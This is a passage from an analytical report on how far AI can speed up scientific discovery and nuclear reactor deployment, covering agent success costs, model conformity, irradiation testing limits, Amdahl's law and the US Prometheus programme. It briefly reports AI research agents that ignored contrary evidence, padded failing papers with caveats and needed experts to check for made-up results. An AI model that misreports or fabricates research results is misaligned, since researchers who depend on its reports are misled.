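The system wrote up only five of its methods as papers, which works out to about $20,000 per paper. These figures probably leave out the pay of the three experts who supervised the work and checked for made-up results.

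"Success" here means beating the starting method on a benchmark, and some of the gains were small. The best method for speeding up language models raised output from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, a 1.9% gain that could be partly luck after hundreds of attempts. The human reviewers liked the ideas but found the testing inadequate, with important comparisons missing.

Both bad ideas and programming errors kept the success rate low. Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60% had ended early because of programming errors. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 ideas were properly tested, and 21 of those (4.7%) succeeded. With flawless programming, the same 1,100 tests might have produced about 50 successes at roughly $2,000 each.

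### Many models, similar ideas

Bisht and colleagues, mostly at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, doubt that better programming or larger models will be enough. They first made the argument in May 2026 and have since revised it. They accept that AI systems are useful assistants, but see four obstacles to autonomous discovery in the natural sciences:

- **Choice of problem.** AI projects favour questions with plenty of data and a number to optimise. A battery researcher can ask a program for a solid that conducts lithium well, but someone has to decide whether conductivity is really what holds batteries back.
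- **Missing knowledge.** Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of what people learn by working in a laboratory, so models can't learn it from them.
- **Conformity.** Developers train models towards answers that human raters prefer, which tends to make the answers less varied.
- **Weak feedback.** Many tests reward a single correct prediction, while real research means changing one's mind as results come in.

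Bisht and colleagues cite some evidence for the last of these. In a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, which two of them co-wrote, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary results in only 26% of cases. That fits the behaviour of the agents that kept adding caveats to failing papers.

To test for conformity, the team gave 102 papers on materials and biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses per paper. The team used software to rate how similar two hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Two hypotheses about the same materials paper averaged 0.72 if they came from the same model and 0.64 if they came from different developers' models. Hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39, so shared scientific language alone doesn't explain the high scores.

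Asking more models also added little variety on another measure, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6.

The experiment didn't include any people for comparison, which is a serious weakness. The instructions were to propose a hypothesis based on a gap identified in the paper, and ten scientists given the same instructions might have had similar ideas too. The experiment also doesn't show that training on human preferences made the models' ideas similar, since the models shared much of their other training text.

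The similarity matters whatever its cause. If 2% of ideas are good, 50 independent ideas have a 64% chance of including at least one good one. If the 50 are really 15 ideas in different words, the chance falls to 26%. Agreement between several models is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the models may share the same mistake.

One of the team's remedies is to have AI systems register every hypothesis publicly before testing it, as researchers must for clinical trials. A program could do this automatically. Registration would also help with unreported failures, because outsiders could then count them.

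### When the cost of checking decides

The strongest counterargument is that today's failures may not last and a low success rate hardly matters if attempts are cheap. ARIA's scores rose steeply over about six months of model releases. DeepScientist used 2025 models that often failed at programming, whereas the agents in the 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues handled programming well. More computing may also bring more successes. In a one-week trial, DeepScientist found one improvement with four chips and eleven with sixteen, though these counts are too small to establish a trend.

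Bisht and colleagues answer that a larger model still can't learn from failed experiments that nobody wrote down. They may be right, but an agent that can run thousands of cheap experiments can collect its own failures. They accept that autonomous discovery is easier in mathematics, where a proof checker can find a mistake in seconds. The disagreement is therefore largely about cost:

cost per success = (cost of a proposal + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

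In an invented example, an AI system charges $20 per proposal and 2% of its proposals work. The checks are always right.

| Check | Cost per check | Cost per success | If proposals were free | If 4% worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer run | $1 | $1,050 | $50 | $525 |
| Laboratory sample | $5,000 | $251,000 | $250,000 | $125,500 |

When the check is a computer run, the proposals account for nearly all of the cost, so cheaper AI makes discovery much cheaper. When the check is a laboratory sample, even free proposals would save less than half a per cent, so large savings require better proposals or a cheaper check.

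Some research done entirely on computers is also expensive to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that a thorough review took days of an expert's time. At $100 an hour, two eight-hour days would cost $1,600, more than either Claude agent spent on its model.

A simulation can reduce the number of expensive tests. Suppose a simulation costs $10 per proposal, passes 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, two of them good, it would pass on average 1.8 good and 9.8 bad. Making and simulating all 100 costs $3,000, and testing the 11.6 that pass costs $58,000, so each success costs about $34,000, compared with $251,000 without the simulation. If the simulation wrongly passed half of the bad proposals, each success would cost about $143,000.

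## From a computer design to a working power plant

Checking a reactor design takes time as well as money. Even a perfect design has to go through fuel tests and safety reviews, and the plant has to be built and started up before it produces electricity. AI can speed up some of these stages much more than others.

### A three-year reactor with a twenty-year-old fuel programme

Mark-0, a small test reactor from the Californian company Antares Nuclear, is one of the fastest recent examples. It has a graphite core, and sealed pipes of sodium are meant to carry the heat away without pumps. Power Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026) gives most of the company's dates:

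| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2002–2020 | The US Department of Energy (DOE) develops the fuel type and tests it in a reactor |
| 2023 | Founders start Antares |
| October 2025 | A supplier, BWX Technologies, begins making the fuel |
| January 2026 | Antares starts machining the core, and the DOE approves a preliminary safety analysis |
| 4 June 2026 | The chain reaction sustains itself for the first time |
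| 2027 (planned) | A successor, Mark-1, produces electricity for six months |
| 2028 (planned) | The first military customers receive power |

On 4 June the multiplication factor, k, reached 1, but the reactor released almost no measurable heat. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) explains that such a "zero-power" test checks the physics models, the control rods and the shape of the core, and doesn't need flowing coolant. The test can't show whether the reactor would survive months at full temperature. Mark-0 is therefore closer to a laboratory result than to a working prototype, and Antares has already taken it apart to make way for Mark-1.

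Antares got this far in about three years partly by avoiding slow steps. For more than six months, it tested how the design handles heat in an electrically heated prototype. Such a prototype needs no nuclear approval, and engineers can take it apart safely. Antares also chose a fuel that others had already tested. Its chief executive, Jordan Bramble, credits the company's speed to a "fully qualified" specification from Project Pele, a military programme to build a transportable reactor.

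That fuel consists of TRISO particles, grains of uranium fuel about the size of millet seeds, each sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic. Engineers have worked on such particles since the 1960s. In 2002, the DOE began a new programme to qualify them. In its first main test, about 300,000 particles were in a reactor at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) from December 2006 to November 2009, and none of their coatings failed. Further tests in the reactor continued until 2020. Antares would probably still be waiting for results if it had needed a new fuel.

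### Why irradiation takes years

A neutron that hits an atom in steel can knock it out of place. Over time this damage makes the metal swell, harden and crack more easily. Engineers measure it in displacements per atom, the average number of times that each atom has left its place. The basic length of a test is

years in the test reactor = damage over the part's lifetime ÷ damage per year in the test reactor.

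If a part will undergo 50 displacements per atom in service and a test reactor causes 10 a year, the test takes five years. Technicians must then wait for the sample to become less radioactive before they can examine it behind thick shielding.

A more powerful test reactor would help only up to a point. Between collisions, displaced atoms drift through the metal, and some fall back into place while others gather into clusters or leave holes. The same number of collisions in a tenth of the time may therefore cause different damage. Beams of charged atoms can cause years' worth of displacements in days, but only in a layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They are useful for comparing candidate alloys, but much less useful for showing that a finished part will last.

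Simulation can replace some tests when the physics is well understood and researchers have measured similar materials. Programs can calculate k, temperatures and many stresses, and estimate how a known fuel will behave at a temperature between two that researchers have tested. A new alloy is harder to simulate because the program needs measurements of how the alloy swells and slowly deforms under neutron irradiation. The alloy may also fail in a way the program doesn't model.

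Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that a project at INL and the University of Wyoming will use a language model to connect established programs that predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel, pass data between them and catch common errors. The chemist Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, hopes to reduce the number of expensive experiments, but says the model won't be "inventing new physics".

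AI could also save time by choosing better candidates, without shortening any test. If one alloy in four passes a five-year test and a laboratory tests them one after another, it will need four attempts on average, or 20 years. If AI raises the pass rate to one in two, the average falls to 10 years. The laboratory could also save time by testing several alloys at once, but it would still need at least five years to find one that passes.

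### What faster design can save

Suppose a step takes up a share f of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same. The whole project then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, the limit that applied earlier to AI writing code. Consider an invented reactor project that takes 12 years, two of them for design, so f is 2 ÷ 12, or one sixth. If design became instant, f/s would be zero and the speed-up would be

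1 ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 1.2.

The project would still take 10 years. Making design just twice as fast would save one year. But if every stage took half as long, the project would take six years.

The table divides the same project into stages. One column applies two targets of Prometheus, a US government AI project that aims to make design and licensing ten times as fast and manufacturing three times as fast.

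| Stage | Now | Instant design | Prometheus targets | Every stage halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 years | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fuel and material tests | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Licensing | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Construction and start-up | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10** | **7.4** | **6** |

With the Prometheus targets, the project would finish 38% sooner. But testing and construction would take 6.5 of the remaining 7.4 years, so further gains in design or paperwork would save little time.

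In a real project, stages overlap. BWX Technologies was making fuel for Antares three months before the DOE approved the preliminary safety analysis. Speeding up a stage only helps if something else is waiting for it, so the formula can exaggerate the benefit.

### Prometheus

INL leads Prometheus as part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. INL's director, John Wagner, described the project to Congress on 7 January 2026. According to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*, he promised a demonstration reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", on a schedule up to five times as fast.

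A fivefold speed-up would cut the hypothetical project to 2.4 years, less time than its fuel and material tests take. Wagner seems aware of this problem. He called the discovery and qualification of materials "one of the most-persistent bottlenecks in nuclear innovation", and said that automated experiments in a companion project, VULCAN, could cut that work from decades to years.

In February INL announced that Nvidia would join Prometheus. According to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026), the partners want to run INL's simulation programs on Nvidia's chips, build AI agents that pass work between those programs, and develop digital twins of reactors, like the one planned for the SPARC tokamak. They intend to check the twins against data from two INL reactors. One of them, MARVEL, had not started up by late November.

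The project has since grown to 32 partners, and its public aims have become more cautious. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) announced in July that the DOE had selected Prometheus for $60 million over three years, if Congress provides the money. Companies have committed more than $200 million in cash, software, data and computers. The announcement refers to "human-in-the-loop workflows", which implies more than minimal human intervention. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* page now calls AI "super intelligence", but the system it describes for reactor operations monitors reactors and recommends actions while people stay in charge.

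Argonne National Laboratory, another partner, lists the targets used in the table, along with halving both the number of operating staff and the overall time to deploy a reactor. It also lists what the team has done so far:

- It created what Argonne calls the first digital twin of an operating reactor.
- It showed that AI could control a simulated small reactor.
- It reduced an engineering analysis from days to hours.
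- It designed hardware with AI that operators installed in an active test reactor.

The last of these is the most interesting because the hardware physically exists. But Argonne doesn't name the part or say whether it works better than one that people designed. It also doesn't identify the analysis that now takes hours. If that analysis used to take four days in a 12-year project, the time saved is tiny unless engineers repeat the analysis hundreds of times.

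As of December 2026, Prometheus had a prototype of its software but no reactor. INL aims to release the full version by March 2027. It would provide far better evidence than the present list if it kept its promise to compare every claimed gain with a baseline recorded before anyone used the AI tools, and to publish the data so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

INL has also helped test automatic control on a real reactor. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports that researchers remotely adjusted the power of Purdue University's small research reactor without a person making each change, then added a reinforcement learning model to make the system more autonomous. According to INL, the system works alongside the reactor's safety controls and can't override them. This is sensible, but it means the AI adjusts the reactor only within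 limits that conventional equipment enforces.

### Licence applications

AI already helps with the paperwork for real reactors. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium in Wyoming. Gates said in October that TerraPower uses AI to check plans and designs and to prepare documents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. Microsoft has built a tool for INL that reads engineering documents and drafts the safety reports that accompany licence applications.

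Measured results are scarce. Jackson Harter, an INL scientist who built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate Natrium, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can "maybe get you between 70 and 90% of the way there", after which an expert has to examine the result. Like the productivity estimates from Anthropic's staff, this is an experienced user's estimate of his own work, and it covers only the drafting. If an applicant spends one year writing and the regulator spends another reviewing, writing ten times as fast shortens the total from two years to 1.1. Review could even take longer if easier writing leads applicants to submit more pages.

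Regulators could also use AI, for instance to find earlier decisions about similar equipment. But AI may miss the same problem in both the application and the review, particularly if the applicant and the regulator use the same model. No one seems to have published measurements yet of how often this happens or how much time AI has saved the NRC.

### The reactors that started in 2026

President Trump ordered the DOE in May 2025 to get at least three new test reactors critical by 4 July 2026. Many people thought this impossible, but four made it. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), a repost and so a weak source, counts seven new US designs by 22 November, including two tested at a government site in Nevada outside the DOE's pilot programmes:

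| Reactor | Developer | First critical | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | April–May | Physics experiment |
| Mark-0 | Antares | 4 June | Zero-power test, since dismantled |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Began raising its power in June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Physics test |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Zero-power test |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | 5 August | Cleared in November for unrestricted operation |
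| eVinci test reactor | Westinghouse | 24 August | One-fifth scale, later tested at 663 °C |

Valar had hoped to do more than this by July. In Power Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), the company says that reaching criticality proves a reactor's physics, and that operating at power proves its engineering because cooling, shielding and controls then have to work together. By that standard, most of the seven have proved their physics but not their engineering.

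There is little sign that AI sped up these reactor projects. The Department of Energy (2026) credits its new authorisation process, which lets the DOE rather than the NRC approve test reactors, and doesn't mention AI. Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said in the same announcement that "the hardest problem in nuclear was never the physics" and that the country had forgotten how to build. Engineers at these companies may well have used AI for calculations or documents. Several of the companies are Prometheus partners, but four reactors were already critical when the DOE selected that project for funding, so it can hardly explain their speed. Dalton (2026) reports in *Oklo And INL Team Up On Using AI* that Oklo agreed to use the Prometheus platform only in May, three months before Groves-1 went critical.

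These start-ups will also make it harder to measure what AI contributes. If reactors take half as long to deploy in 2029, the new approval process, fresh investment and experienced builders could each account for some of the gain. A fair comparison would need similar projects under the same rules, some with the AI tools and some without, and there may not be enough reactors for that.

### Can intelligence get round the delays?

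In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that slow experiments, missing data, regulations and physical laws limit what intelligence can do. But he argues that very capable AI would find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. He thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten. He argues mostly from biology, where a researcher can often test an idea on cells within days.

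In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect the limits to matter more. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and getting those products widely adopted. The later stages depend on how fast people and organisations can change, and they are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work.

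The reactors of 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where the delays come from, since a change in the rules seems to have mattered more than any new design tool. But they also show that such delays can shrink quickly when a government wants results, as four test reactors went critical within 14 months of the order. If AI provided a cheap, safe design, more governments might decide to hurry.

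Antares' choice of fuel let it design around years of irradiation testing, which is close to what Amodei has in mind. An AI system could presumably find many such shortcuts, but this one depended on tests that the DOE had spent nearly two decades running. The approach works best for reactors made of familiar materials. A reactor that runs much hotter or lasts much longer will often need materials that nobody has tested under those conditions, so the forecasts of far better reactors depend on the designs that can skip the fewest tests.

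The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) is optimistic about the search for new energy technologies because there are far more possible materials than researchers could ever make. Its examples include batteries, catalysts and materials that capture carbon dioxide. AI will probably help improve these sooner than reactor steel, because laboratories can test early versions of them fairly quickly. The agency also recognises that discoveries must still go through prototypes and large-scale production, which have historically taken decades for many energy technologies.

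Amodei's position looks stronger over a longer period, because a material has to pass its main irradiation tests only once and later reactors that use it can rely on the same data. After that, the pace would depend on licensing, factories and construction. The fastest estimates of how quickly automated factories could multiply don't include the years needed to license a reactor.

Suppose an AI system proposes an excellent new alloy at the start of 2027 and it passes a five-year test on its first attempt. If licensing, manufacturing and construction then take half as long as in the invented project, the first plant will start operating in mid-2035. That would be remarkably fast for a reactor with a new structural material, but it would leave less than five years to build enough plants to make energy "wildly abundant" by the end of the 2030s, as Altman expects.
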